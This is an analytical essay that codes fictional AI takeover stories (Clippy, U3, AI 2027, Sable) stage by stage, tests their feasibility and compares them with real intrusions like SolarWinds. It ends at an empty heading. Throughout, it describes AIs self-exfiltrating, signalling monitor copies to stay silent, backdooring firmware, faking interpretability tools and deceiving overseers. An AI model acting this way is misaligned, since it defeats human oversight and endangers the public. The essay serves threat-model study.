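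Gwern is most careful in the passage where Clippy buys computing power on Saturday. Cloud companies check customers' identities and limit how much a new account can rent, so Clippy uses stolen credentials, pays some people to hack themselves, and appears on video calls with a synthetic face to have its limits raised. It then spends $50 million an hour. At that rate $500 million lasts ten hours, and Clippy's money does begin to run out on Sunday.

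The amount, $50 million an hour, is harder to accept than the method. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists an A100, an older data-centre chip, at $1.35 an hour. At that price, $50 million an hour would rent 37 million A100s, with about the computing power of 12 million H100s, the next generation. Epoch AI estimated the world's entire stock of AI chips in late 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Either Clippy is paying far above the normal price for whatever chips are available, or the story takes place in a later year with many more chips, which is possible because it is set in "20XX". Gwern also writes that the amount is more than Clippy needs.

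### The Linux flaw

Clippy uses its new computers to search for an unknown flaw that would let it into as many machines as possible. A bug report leads it to one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Android phones and many household gadgets. Gwern explains that the flaw lets an intruder write to protected files, that Clippy keeps its access through a backdoor and an extra user account with a dull name, and that this gives it some hours before anybody notices.

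But permission to write to protected files is a privilege on a machine that the intruder still has to reach, and many home computers sit behind a router that refuses unsolicited connections. Gwern reports only that the worm hit the public internet over fifteen minutes, so Spread is compressed.

The figure of a billion devices also needs explaining. Clippy keeps only devices with enough computing power, "such as discrete GPUs", and Gwern puts production of these GPUs at over 100 million a year. Reaching a billion with them alone would take about ten years' production, all still working, online and running Linux, but most gaming PCs run Windows. Phones could make up the number, but they have much less computing power.

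### A billion devices as one computer

A 50-terabyte model would fill about 2,100 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, as some high-end gaming cards have. To run it, Clippy could put part of the model on each card and pass the intermediate results from card to card. *Petals* (2022), from the same year as the story, describes a system that did this over the internet with a model of 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

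The main drawback is delay. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending results from one site to the next took about 58 milliseconds, compared with 10 in a data centre, and communication took up more than half the running time. With 2,100 cards in a line, delays of that length would total about two minutes per token. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) gives about 0.12 seconds for sending one token's data between distant clusters, which would bring the total to about four minutes.

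The cards can work on other tasks while they wait, so Clippy would follow each line of thought very slowly but could follow thousands at once. Chen and colleagues intend their system for work that suits this, such as processing large sets of documents. Clippy recognizes the same trade-off in Gwern's 2022 story, where it decides that its poorly connected machines are no good for training a new model from scratch but "great" for search, because it can try many possibilities separately.

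Gwern also has Clippy make smaller copies of itself, including some that are 1% less capable and 1% of the size. Gwern says these fit on ordinary smartphones, but 1% of 50 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, which is more than many phones can store and far more than any phone's working memory. To run comfortably on a phone, a copy would have to be closer to a ten-thousandth of the original size. Gwern also mentions much smaller special-purpose copies, which could fit but would be far less capable than Clippy.

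Training is harder than running because the machines also have to coordinate changes to the model. In the simplest arrangement, each machine trains a full copy of the model on different data and exchanges its changes with the others. Epoch AI calculates that naively training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home broadband would take 5,000 years, with each exchange taking eight days. At two bytes per parameter, Clippy has 25 trillion parameters, so one exchange would take ten months, whereas Gwern allows "several hours".

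Recent methods could close that gap, at least in theory. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. They compressed the changes to the model more than 146-fold and exchanged them once every 30 training steps. The same savings would cut Clippy's ten months per step to under two hours. But they had about 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight data-centre GPUs, and every participant downloaded the changes from all the others. Half a billion devices couldn't do that. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is tight, exchanging less data with more neighbours works better than exchanging more data with fewer. That might help, but no gaming PC or phone could hold a 50-terabyte model.

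Small machines therefore have to split the model between them for training too. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) did this with volunteers' computers, most of which had consumer graphics cards. It trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, using 330 machines in total and about 60 at any one time. The model was split into seven stages, and a compression method from *Subspace Networks* (2025) cut the data passing between them a hundredfold. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster. So, for a small model on good connections, a LessWrong commenter with supercomputing experience was much too pessimistic in calling it absurd that Clippy could come within five orders of magnitude of its original performance on scattered cloud machines.

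The volunteers' machines were better than most of Clippy's would be. Each needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed. Failures became more common in tests at 50 and 100 megabits. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, which suggests Clippy could cope with people switching their computers off. However, the company behind the project kept the first and last stages on its own machines, and the volunteers had agreed to run their graphics cards heavily for days. Clippy would have to run half a billion devices that heavily without their owners noticing the heat, noise or slowness. Gwern explains how Clippy hides its installation but not how it hides these effects.

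The size of the model is a bigger problem. Each stage of the *Agora* model held about 1.2 billion parameters, and a typical volunteer machine took about 0.4 seconds to receive and process a piece of work. Clippy's 25 trillion parameters would need about 20,000 such stages, and one piece of work would take over two hours to pass through them. Clippy's successor is a thousand times larger, so it would need about 20 million stages, and a single pass would take about three months. Training takes thousands of updates, each building on the last, but in the story Clippy finishes in days.

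This extrapolation is crude, because the designer of such a large model would try to put more of it side by side. Chen and colleagues note that splitting individual layers across machines requires such frequent communication that it is practical only on tightly connected machines. Epoch AI mentions experiments that place a model's separate "expert" parts on different computers. This approach might shorten the line considerably, but nobody has tried it at anything like Clippy's scale.

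Gwern recognizes that training is the weak point and concedes in the story that the largest botnet would take "an exceedingly long time" to train such a model, and that humans would shut it down first. Clippy gets around this because it has done more research than humans have on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with size, data and computing power, and has found a training method that cuts decades to days. If the coder crosses out Clippy's superior research, all that remains is a new method that the story doesn't describe. This is the only flagged step in the table, and the rest of the story depends on it.

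### Drones, suppliers and the shutdown

On Monday LevAIthan, a far larger AI at a national laboratory, detects what is happening and tells its overseers to push "the big red button". While they run LevAIthan again to rule out a false alarm, Clippy hijacks drones through their wi-fi and online control services and flies them at the laboratory. The building's safety systems then set off explosive fuses meant to cut its power and connections.

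Gwern describes the destruction but says little about what makes it possible. Clippy has been "modeling its confrère", but the reader never learns how it found out where LevAIthan was or how the laboratory's safety systems worked. Wi-fi explains how a command could reach a drone, but not why the drone would obey it. Nobody seems to notice that the drones have gone missing. Afterwards the emergency response "ensures no repair", but the story doesn't explain why.

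On Tuesday, Clippy gets into a secret private supercomputer through its owner's air-conditioning repairman and a dairy-herd management service, both of which rely on unmaintained software. Entry is stated because Gwern gives both a route and a weakness. The path from the suppliers to the supercomputer is compressed into the word "eventually". Gwern skips how Clippy learned about the secret machine and got permission to run programs there. The machine can run only a few copies of Clippy at once, so its owner would have good reason to notice them.

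People trace the attacks to the botnet on Wednesday and begin disconnecting parts of the internet on Thursday, the day the successor is ready. Gwern argues that the shutdown would be incomplete because there are too many cables, satellites and microwave links, and plenty of people are desperate to get back online. This explains how some copies would survive and stay in contact, but not how a model spread over millions of machines keeps working after losing many of its connections. Gwern compares losing copies to losing skin cells, suggesting that the losses don't matter, but doesn't explain how Clippy replaces the lost capacity.

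The story also doesn't explain what keeps the electricity on. On LessWrong, PoignardAzur argued that people could shut down internet exchanges and major data centres within minutes, and that even if Clippy killed everyone, it would have to keep power plants and factories going with whatever robots it had. Gwern answered that Russia had spent about a decade trying to gain the ability to cut off even one country's internet, and that computers need much less electricity than a whole civilisation does. Even if Clippy needs less electricity, somebody or something still has to run the power plants.

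### Which jokes the plot needs

Much of the story is satire, so a coder has to decide which jokes to treat as claims. The coder can restate each joke literally and check whether anything later in the story depends on it. The Linux flaw affects "14 squillion" devices, but the number doesn't matter because Clippy uses only a billion of them. The joke about researchers who can't count as low as 50 terabytes does matter, because Clippy wouldn't have escaped if an alarm had gone off.

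The dairy-herd service and the whole supercomputer event could be cut. Most of Clippy's devices are already training the successor, and the story would end the same way without the extra machine. The drone attack is more important to the plot, although it is written as a comedy routine with an audience that shouts "No!" LevAIthan has recognised the threat and is asking for action, so Clippy must either silence it or rely on LevAIthan's overseers to keep double-checking until Thursday.

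Near the end, Gwern writes that Clippy's successor "doesn't really think or plan". When a reader asked whether the line was sincere, Gwern confirmed that it was meant to mock people who dismiss AI in such terms. A coder who took it literally would contradict the rest of the table, where the AI carries out steps that require planning.

The story also has an annotated version with links to real research. Gwern told LessWrong readers that the aim was for people to first dismiss the details as "made up technobabble" and then discover the sources. Coders should say which version they used. A linked paper isn't enough to code a step as stated, because it may show that something is possible without showing that Clippy had the means to do it.

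## Worked example: an AI that already runs inside its developer's network

An AI that works for its own developer starts with access that an outside attacker would have to gain. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, builds a story on that advantage in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). He calls it a "worst nightmare" that could plausibly happen, but says it isn't a prediction.

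The AI, U3, belongs to a fictional company called OpenEye. By October 2025 it writes almost all of the company's code. Soon it runs most of its experiments unprompted, and employees skim at most 1% of them. It also works in security, where it reads every log and proposed code change and inspects the camera footage. U3 reasons in strings of numbers that its overseers mostly can't interpret, so nobody notices that its goals have drifted from the ones OpenEye intended. In March 2026 it begins to take over.

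The table starts there and ends with attacks on satellites in the final war. It leaves out the biological laboratories and hidden factories. As in the Clippy table, an asterisk marks a step that the writer explains only by the AI's superiority, and one cell holds two steps.

| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
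| Takes over OpenEye's data centres | Supplied | Supplied | Stated | Compressed | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Gets into Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres | Supplied | Stated | Compressed | Stated | Compressed | OpenEye's checks: supplied. US surveillance: skipped | | |
| Reaches the internet and acquires its own chips | Stated | Stated | Compressed | | | Stated | Stated | |
| Replaces rival AIs | Skipped | Compressed | | Skipped | | Compressed | Stated | |
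| Deceives US and Chinese intelligence | Skipped | Compressed | | | | Skipped | Stated | |
| Orders a US ship to attack a Chinese base | Skipped | Compressed* | | Compressed | | Skipped | Stated | Stated |
| Disables satellites | Skipped | Skipped | | Skipped | | | Stated | Stated |

The first three events need 20 steps, five of which are unexplained. The last four also need 20 steps, but 14 are unexplained. The six that Clymer explains all fall under Effect or Recovery denial, so they cover what U3 does inside each system but not how it got in.

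### What the job supplies

U3 already runs on OpenEye's systems and wrote most of their code, which covers both Preparation and Entry. U3 also spreads through its coding work. It hides malware in the company's programs, and engineers copy the malware whenever they copy their code to a new machine.

U3's job doesn't give it all the access it needs. Code for an experiment doesn't normally have permission to rewrite a machine's firmware, and chip makers commonly sign firmware so that the hardware will reject anyone else's version. Clymer writes that the malware "gives U3 full command" over the machines but doesn't explain how, so the Privilege step is compressed.

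The story states the concealment step. OpenEye uses copies of U3 as monitors and stages fake rebellions to check that the copies report what they see. U3 gets around this by giving the copies a signal that no human tester would think of, such as an obscure fact about the internet, so they know that this rebellion is real. If the coder crosses out U3's cleverness, OpenEye still has a real weakness because it relies on copies of U3 to report U3.

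### The six-month clean-up

U3 then replaces the firmware on OpenEye's Nvidia GPUs and alters the bootloaders, the programs that start each machine's operating system. Both changes may survive wiping the disks and reinstalling everything. U3 estimates that human cleanup would take nearly six months, and that OpenEye probably wouldn't accept the delay.

Clymer's figures make this believable. In late 2025, OpenEye's closest American competitors are four months behind it, and a Chinese competitor is seven months behind. If OpenEye stood still for six months while the others kept their pace, it would be two months behind the Americans and one month ahead of the Chinese. So the story attributes recovery denial to the owner's refusal to accept the delay, which is easier to believe than a machine that nobody can repair.

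But OpenEye could also switch U3 off, and might do so if it thought U3 had betrayed it. U3 therefore plants evidence that an outside attacker tampered with its memory, and plans to confess that it was tampered with and offer its help. Recovery denial here requires both that the repair cost too much and that OpenEye blame the wrong culprit.

### Out of the building with a spy

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, has stolen earlier OpenEye models, but U3's security work has kept it from stealing U3. Now U3 secretly stops guarding against theft and passes a compressed copy of itself to a Mossad informant at the company. Foreign services want the copy and run it in their own data centres, so U3 again becomes a trusted worker.

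But U3 isn't the only guard. In the story, American intelligence officials help to secure OpenEye from late 2025. By February 2026, fewer than twenty people work in its most secret division, and the National Security Agency watches their homes and devices. The informant has to get the copy past that surveillance, and Clymer doesn't explain how. The omission matters because the story describes the surveillance. China and Russia also have U3 "within months", and Clymer doesn't explain how they got it either.

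The story describes the next step more clearly. Russian hackers try U3 out on a hastily set-up cloud server, and it slips onto the internet from there. It takes remote jobs, trades, runs scams and spends the proceeds on chips, until it has the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in scattered clusters. At the chip price used to check Clippy's spending, that much computing power would rent for about $30 million a month, whereas Clippy spends $50 million an hour. U3 keeps its clusters small to avoid attention. It can do this because most of its thinking still happens in OpenEye's data centres, at OpenEye's expense. The story is less clear about how U3 communicates between the data centres and the clusters, describing only orders sent through "obfuscated channels".

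### Where the explanations stop

Between the third and fourth events, Clymer interrupts the story to complain that it is hard to write. Clymer was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to invent a weapon for a superintelligence. The ending seemed clear without the details, because U3 already thought far faster than people and controlled a good share of the world's AI hardware. But Clymer found this appeal to a "superintelligence of the gaps" unsatisfying, and compared it to the god who turns up to resolve a Greek play. Part of Clymer refused to believe the ending without being able to picture it, which is the reason Clymer gives for continuing.

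That complaint is about biology and politics, which the rest of the story covers in much more detail than hacking. U3 "compromises data centers from the outside" and replaces rival AIs with imitations that share its goals. The story doesn't explain how U3 gets in, gets permission to replace a working model, or builds an imitation good enough to fool the people who use the original every day. Clymer warns that these guesses are probably far off, and asks readers with objections to remember the gap between a "Sunday afternoon blogger" and U3, which repeats the earlier appeal to superiority.

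U3 holds back once, when rival AIs defend some of the data centres so strongly that it decides an attack isn't worth the risk. This concession is useful because it means that defence can work in this world and that U3 has something to lose by being caught. But Clymer never returns to these data centres, even though at least one rival, Claudius, has already accused U3 of being misaligned, and an uncompromised AI in a well-defended data centre would be the obvious source of help for governments during the plague.

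The dates are also a problem. U3 takes over OpenEye's machines in March 2026, and in the same month it is already listening in on Chinese and American intelligence and leaving a forged message for an assistant in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound. Break-ins take time, and U3 has had almost none. The stolen copies can't explain this, since they take months to reach China. The story also has the war begin in July and the plague follow two weeks later, in "June", but that is presumably a harmless slip.

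One detail in the story could fill several of these gaps. OpenEye's defence division works with about thirty small teams in government agencies and contractors. If U3 does that division's work, it may already be inside American military and intelligence networks, and its access there would be supplied. Clymer doesn't make this connection, so the coder can't either.

The satellite row has the least detail in the table. The story does say that the satellites go dark because malware overheats critical components. But U3 would also need a way to reach a satellite, the authority to command it, and knowledge of which component to overheat. Learning that would require the development and testing that Assante and Lee describe for industrial attacks. The coder should leave out an earlier line about satellites falling from the sky, because it is part of the war between the US and China and nothing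 attributes it to U3.

### The order to the ship

In July 2026 U3 calls a US naval ship off the coast of Taiwan and, in the voice of a military commander, orders it to strike a Chinese base before the base strikes the ship. An officer checks the codes given on the call against a list on board, finds that they match, and approves the attack. To explain how U3 made the call, Clymer writes that compromising military communications is hard for human cyber units, which have occasionally managed it, but "easy enough for U3".

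The matching codes are a result rather than an explanation, and working backwards from them gives a list of conditions that must all hold.

| What must already be true | Column | What the story offers |
|---|---|---|
| U3 knows which ship to call, who can approve a strike and whose orders that person will accept | Preparation | Nothing |
| The call arrives on a channel that the ship trusts | Entry | U3 finds this easy |
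| U3 has the codes that are valid at that moment | Privilege | The codes match |
| The officer believes the caller | Effect | A convincing voice, after months of forged evidence that China is about to invade Taiwan |
| Nobody on the ship or ashore checks with the real commander in time | Concealment | Nothing |
| Naval procedure lets the officer approve a strike on these grounds | None, because this is a fact about the navy | Nothing |
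| The ship has weapons in range and a location for the base | None | Nothing, though a warship there could well have both |

Soldiers and sailors who authenticate a caller by voice generally rely on a secret that both sides already hold. The US military's DRYAD system, for example, uses printed sheets. One person reads out a challenge, and only someone with the same sheet can look up the right reply. Each sheet expires after a set period. The procedure for ordering a strike on China is presumably stricter, and its details are secret.

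Clymer's officer "thumbs through" the codes, which suggests that they are on paper too. A network intrusion can't reveal what is on paper in a ship's safe. U3 would have to reach the place that produces the codes, or a person who has a copy, while the codes were still valid. Either route would be enough, so this is an OR, but the story mentions neither. It discusses only the break-in to the communication channel, which wouldn't give U3 the codes unless they also travelled over that channel.

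The chain of command is a further obstacle. Under Title 10 of the US Code, it normally runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander responsible for the region. Officers at several headquarters would normally know about an order to attack China, so a single call to one ship should look strange. U3 partly avoids this problem by wording the order as self-defence. US rules of engagement allow commanders to defend their own units if they are attacked or there is a clear sign that an attack is coming, and the forged invasion plans make the threat believable.

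The remaining gap is the call that the officer could have made to check. U3 might have blocked the call, answered it in the commander's voice, or relied on the officer being in too much of a hurry to make it. One sentence giving any of these explanations would have changed Concealment from skipped to stated.

The story explains the aftermath better. The president is as surprised as anyone but won't admit a mistake to voters, China hits the ship that fired, and Congress authorises force. People could still stop the war at this point, and the story gives believable reasons why they don't.

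### *AI 2027*: an AI with no reason to leave

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems because its AI already runs inside its developer's network. The forecast has two endings, and the takeover happens in the one where the fictional company OpenBrain keeps racing against China. Agent-4, the AI that does OpenBrain's research, also handles its cybersecurity. Some copies of Agent-4 watch the network for intruders and constantly test it for weaknesses, which other copies repair.

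Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its successor, Agent-5, and an escape would probably be discovered. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they could be wrong about this. An AI might find it hard to make a successor share its goals, it might expect only mild consequences if the company caught it during a race, and escaped copies could act without waiting for human approval.

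| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself | Supplied | Supplied | | Supplied | | Stated | Stated | |
| Agent-5 gains control of OpenBrain's computers | | | | Stated | | Stated | | |
| Agent-5 gets secrets out of secure government systems | | Supplied | Stated | | | Compressed | Compressed | |
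| Agent-5 makes a deal with a Chinese AI | | Compressed | | | | Skipped | Stated | |
| Agent-5 takes charge of weapons and factories | | Stated | | Stated | | | Stated | Stated |

Agent-5 gets most of its access by persuading people to grant it. It prepares evidence that convinces a committee of company and government representatives to give it more autonomy, including a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that always finds them harmless. Later it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals speed up Agent-5's deployment. These steps count as stated because the story gives the method, which is persuasion.

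The four unexplained steps involve moving information across a boundary that people have closed on purpose. The government runs some copies of Agent-5 on extra-secure systems, and these copies "have ways to subtly convey" secrets to the others. Agent-5 also reaches an agreement with DeepCent-2, whose Chinese developer has cut its main site off from outside networks. The main story doesn't explain how the two AIs communicate or why nobody on either side notices.

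Kokotajlo and colleagues describe human attackers in more detail. Their appendix on Chinese spies' theft of an earlier model, Agent-2, covers the insider who helps, the administrator's credentials, the file size, the connection capacity and the time needed, which is under two hours. But they don't specify whether the thieves fool the live monitoring or switch it off.

### Could an AI take control of its own servers?

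Whether Agent-4 ever hacks OpenBrain is also left open. A note mentions "perhaps even hacking in some cases" as a way for it to hide its research. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, estimates how likely such an attempt would be to succeed. Dean distinguishes three outcomes:

- *Partial subversion*: the AI runs work that nobody monitors, and people can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely.
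- *Full subversion*: the AI controls a whole cluster, including the controls for switching it off, so people would have to intervene physically.
- *Self-exfiltration*: the AI gets a copy of itself onto storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

These are Dean's April 2025 estimates for OpenBrain's best AI at each date.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
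|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The estimates start from a measure Dean calls the hacking horizon. An AI has a horizon of ten hours if it can do half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals ten hours. In January 2025, ten people polled at a security forecasting session estimated the horizon an AI would need to take root control (full administrator control) of its own server in a data centre that could withstand ordinary operations by state hackers. The poll's result was 271 days for root control and 303 days for self-exfiltration. Dean treats both as roughly a year, or 3,000 working hours, and expects OpenBrain's AI to reach that level around October 2027.

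Dean then lowers the odds, because security should improve too. For instance, OpenBrain's Chinese competitor has an AI in December 2027 whose horizon would imply a 50% chance of self-exfiltration, but Dean cuts this to 10% because the security around it is strong. The chance stays above zero because the AI is an insider, well placed to notice mistakes in how people have set up the defences. By then it may also be writing most of the security code, so it could add back doors.

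The December 2027 column depends on a very steep extrapolation. Dean projects that the horizon will rise from 400 hours in August to 200,000 in December, a 500-fold increase in four months, because the forecast ties hacking skill to the speed of AI research once the existing test becomes too easy. The people in the poll estimated only how much skill the takeover would need, so a reader who doubts that AI research will accelerate so much can reject the 80% and still use their threshold. However, ten people are a small group to rely on.

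The story barely uses these odds. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that in November 2027 Agent-5 hasn't compromised the data centre, because the risk of being caught feeding people false code is too high. By mid-2028 OpenBrain has given Agent-5 almost complete control anyway.

### Sable: an insider that has to break back in

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable. The table codes the plot from SuperSummary's study guide to the book. A step missing from the guide may still be in the book, so the table uses "unexplained" for both compressed and skipped steps.

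| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants its plans in later versions of itself | | Supplied | Stated | | | Stated | | |
| Steals its own weights | | Stated | | Unexplained | | Stated | | |
| Runs an independent copy on 2,000 GPUs | Stated | | | | | Unexplained | | |
| Replaces the weights of a new model | | Unexplained | | Unexplained | | Stated | Stated | |
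| Sabotages rival companies | Unexplained | Unexplained | | | | | Stated | |
| Makes people depend on it for cures | | | | | | | | Stated |

Sable's developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs to solve mathematical problems. Sable has no direct access to the internet, but it knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further. It repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems, so that the training will strengthen them in every later version. Sable gains this foothold with unusually little effort, because Galvanic makes the changes for it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that in a video version, Sable fine-tunes its own weights instead. That is simpler to tell, but it adds a step, because Sable needs permission to change its own weights.

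Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks start to work together. SuperSummary writes that they steal the eight-terabyte file of Sable's weights by "one of several possible methods": corporate spies, a software vulnerability, or data hidden in legitimate transfers. The story also gives several possible ways to pay for the GPUs, from cryptocurrency theft to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

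Only one of these options has to work, but they may share a requirement. Unless a spy carries the file out on a drive, all eight terabytes have to leave through Galvanic's network connections, which takes about 18 hours at one gigabit per second or a week at 100 megabits per second. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections after the theft, so that stealing a ten-terabyte model would take over three months. Doing the same at Galvanic would slow every network route.

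Sable also has to return to Galvanic, the company that made it. Galvanic is preparing a smaller model, Sable-mini, and in a passage that AI in Context quotes from the book, "Sable instances break into Galvanic" and overwrite the new model's weights. The phrase gives no method, and this omission is harder to excuse because Galvanic is not a careless company. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they put it at the more paranoid end of the industry to give Sable a challenge.

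Some military AI laboratories stay out of Sable's reach because they aren't connected to outside networks. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such defences would hold for long against a superintelligence. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they doubt that even a massive effort to secure the internet would help much. But Sable isn't a superintelligence yet, and it looks for another way to weaken human control.

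It arranges the release of a virus that gives people several kinds of cancer. Sable-mini can design a cure for each patient in about an hour, so governments devote every GPU in the world to running it. People could still switch Sable-mini off, but patients would then go without treatment. This is the most convincing explanation in the three stories for why nobody takes back control.

### The gaps in common

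The next table shows how many of the steps in each column lack an explanation.

| Column | U3 | *AI 2027* | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Entry | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Foothold | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Privilege | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Spread | 1 of 2 | No steps | No steps |
| Concealment | 4 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Effect | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
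| Recovery denial | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 19 of 40 | 4 of 18 | 6 of 16 |

The numbers are small, other coders would change some of them, and the totals depend on how finely the coder divides each story. Still, Entry and Concealment are the only columns with gaps in all three stories. Apart from Sable's return to Galvanic, every unexplained entry is into an organisation that didn't build the AI and hadn't knowingly let it in: a rival company, an intelligence service, a navy. The AI or its copies monitor the developer's network, but someone else monitors the networks of these other organisations, and the writers rarely explain how the AI evades that monitoring.

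U3 and Sable also share gaps in Preparation and Privilege. Both AIs know their own developer's systems thoroughly because they have worked or trained there. When they attack someone else's systems, they seem to know them equally well and to have whatever permissions they need.

All three explain recovery denial, for which the Clippy table had only gaps. Clean-up costs, political embarrassment, trust and medical dependence give people reasons not to take back control, and an AI that people already rely on can exploit these reasons more easily than a worm can.

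*AI 2027* has the fewest missing steps because people keep installing the AI in the next place it needs to be. Other writers could plot their stories this way, and Clymer nearly does with OpenEye's defence division. A sceptic would then have to dispute the human decisions, such as the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* to keep using Agent-4 after its own safety team warned that it might be misaligned. The rest of that takeover depends on the vote.

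## What the skipped steps demand before an attacker controls a network

The tables in the worked examples show which steps a writer left out, but not how hard those steps are. Finding out how a company formats its email addresses and getting valid codes out of a ship's safe can both be marked "skipped". To separate easy steps from hard ones, the coder writes out what each unexplained step would require.

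| Demand | What the coder asks |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | What does the attacker have to know or work out? |
| Access | Which connection, account or permission does it need to have already? |
| Time | How long does the step take, and does the attacker have to wait for somebody else? |
| Equipment or human hands | What hardware, money or physical help does it need? |
| Exposure | Who could notice, and what records does the step leave? |

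Rodriguez and colleagues similarly assess how difficult each stage of a real attack is, to find where attackers struggle most and defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They consider time, effort, knowledge and scalability, using records of past attacks and experts' estimates, and acknowledge that the results are subjective. They argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make difficult stages easy, for instance by automating part of the search for a zero-day, which can take experts months. A fast and skilled attacker can reduce all four kinds of difficulty largely by itself. Access and exposure also depend on what defenders connect and watch, so the coder lists them separately.

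### SolarWinds: 18,000 downloads, fewer than 100 break-ins

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders stole credentials, read staff email and studied the company's software development for at least nine months. In October 2019 they tested whether they could slip code into Orion while the company's automated system was assembling it. In February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, and from late March to early June customers could download updates that contained it.

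| Group | Size |
|---|---|
| Customers who downloaded a tainted version | Up to 18,000 |
| Customers who installed it | Fewer, but SolarWinds gives no figure |
| Customers who installed it on a server with internet access | Fewer still, again with no figure |
| Customers whom the intruders went on to hack | Fewer than 100 |
| US federal agencies that they entered | 9 |

News reports often said there were 18,000 victims, which SolarWinds calls a mistake. Some customers never installed the update. Others installed it on a server that couldn't reach the internet, so the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders. Where it could, it stayed dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system and sent it to them. The intruders used this information to decide whether to continue. They continued with fewer than one in 180 of the customers who had downloaded the update.

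The backdoor let the intruders contact a machine inside the customer's network. To control the network, they still had to gain the ability to give commands across it and keep giving them. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, told Congress that this was a separate stage of the attack. Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021) quotes him as saying that the intruders had to "rob the victims" of the logins, keys and tokens that legitimate users rely on to move around the network.

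The number of victims was low partly because the intruders were spies who picked organisations with valuable intelligence. GAO warns that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. A different attacker might have entered thousands of networks, but would have had to repeat the follow-up work in each one and risk discovery each time.

FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the intrusion. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021), an alert in late November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye followed this one up and learned that the employee hadn't registered the phone. More than 100 staff joined the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took the SolarWinds software apart and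 found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the details the next day. By then, about 23 months had passed since the intruders first entered SolarWinds, and more than eight months since the first tainted update.

The intruders got in through the trusted update without raising an alarm, but they were detected when they tried to secure a login. A takeover story that gives its AI an undetectable way in still has to account for the later steps, which are easier to detect.

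### Before the break-in

Reconnaissance should give the attacker a target and enough information to choose a way in. Websites, job advertisements and leaked data usually supply much of this, and an AI can read them far faster than a person, but speed doesn't help it find unpublished facts. The SolarWinds intruders needed to know how the company assembled its software, and they learned that from inside. In a coder's table, the research for the main attack would therefore be a complete intrusion with its own row.

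An AI might have done the nine months of research much faster, but it would still have had to wait for SolarWinds to release the next version and for customers to install it. Intelligence won't shorten other people's schedules, so when a plan depends on one, the coder should write down whose it is.

To prepare resources, an attacker must get working tools, servers to direct them from, and accounts that don't lead back to it. Criminals commonly buy or rent these, while spies have them paid for by a government. A skilled attacker can write the tools with less work, but it still has to rent servers from someone, and each account and payment leaves a record.

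Good preparation can make later stages look almost instantaneous. Some criminal groups specialise in getting in and then pass their access to another group. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on incidents the security company investigated in 2025, puts the median time from entry to hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so most of the work is done before the measured interval begins. The figure also covers few cases, since hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

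### Entry

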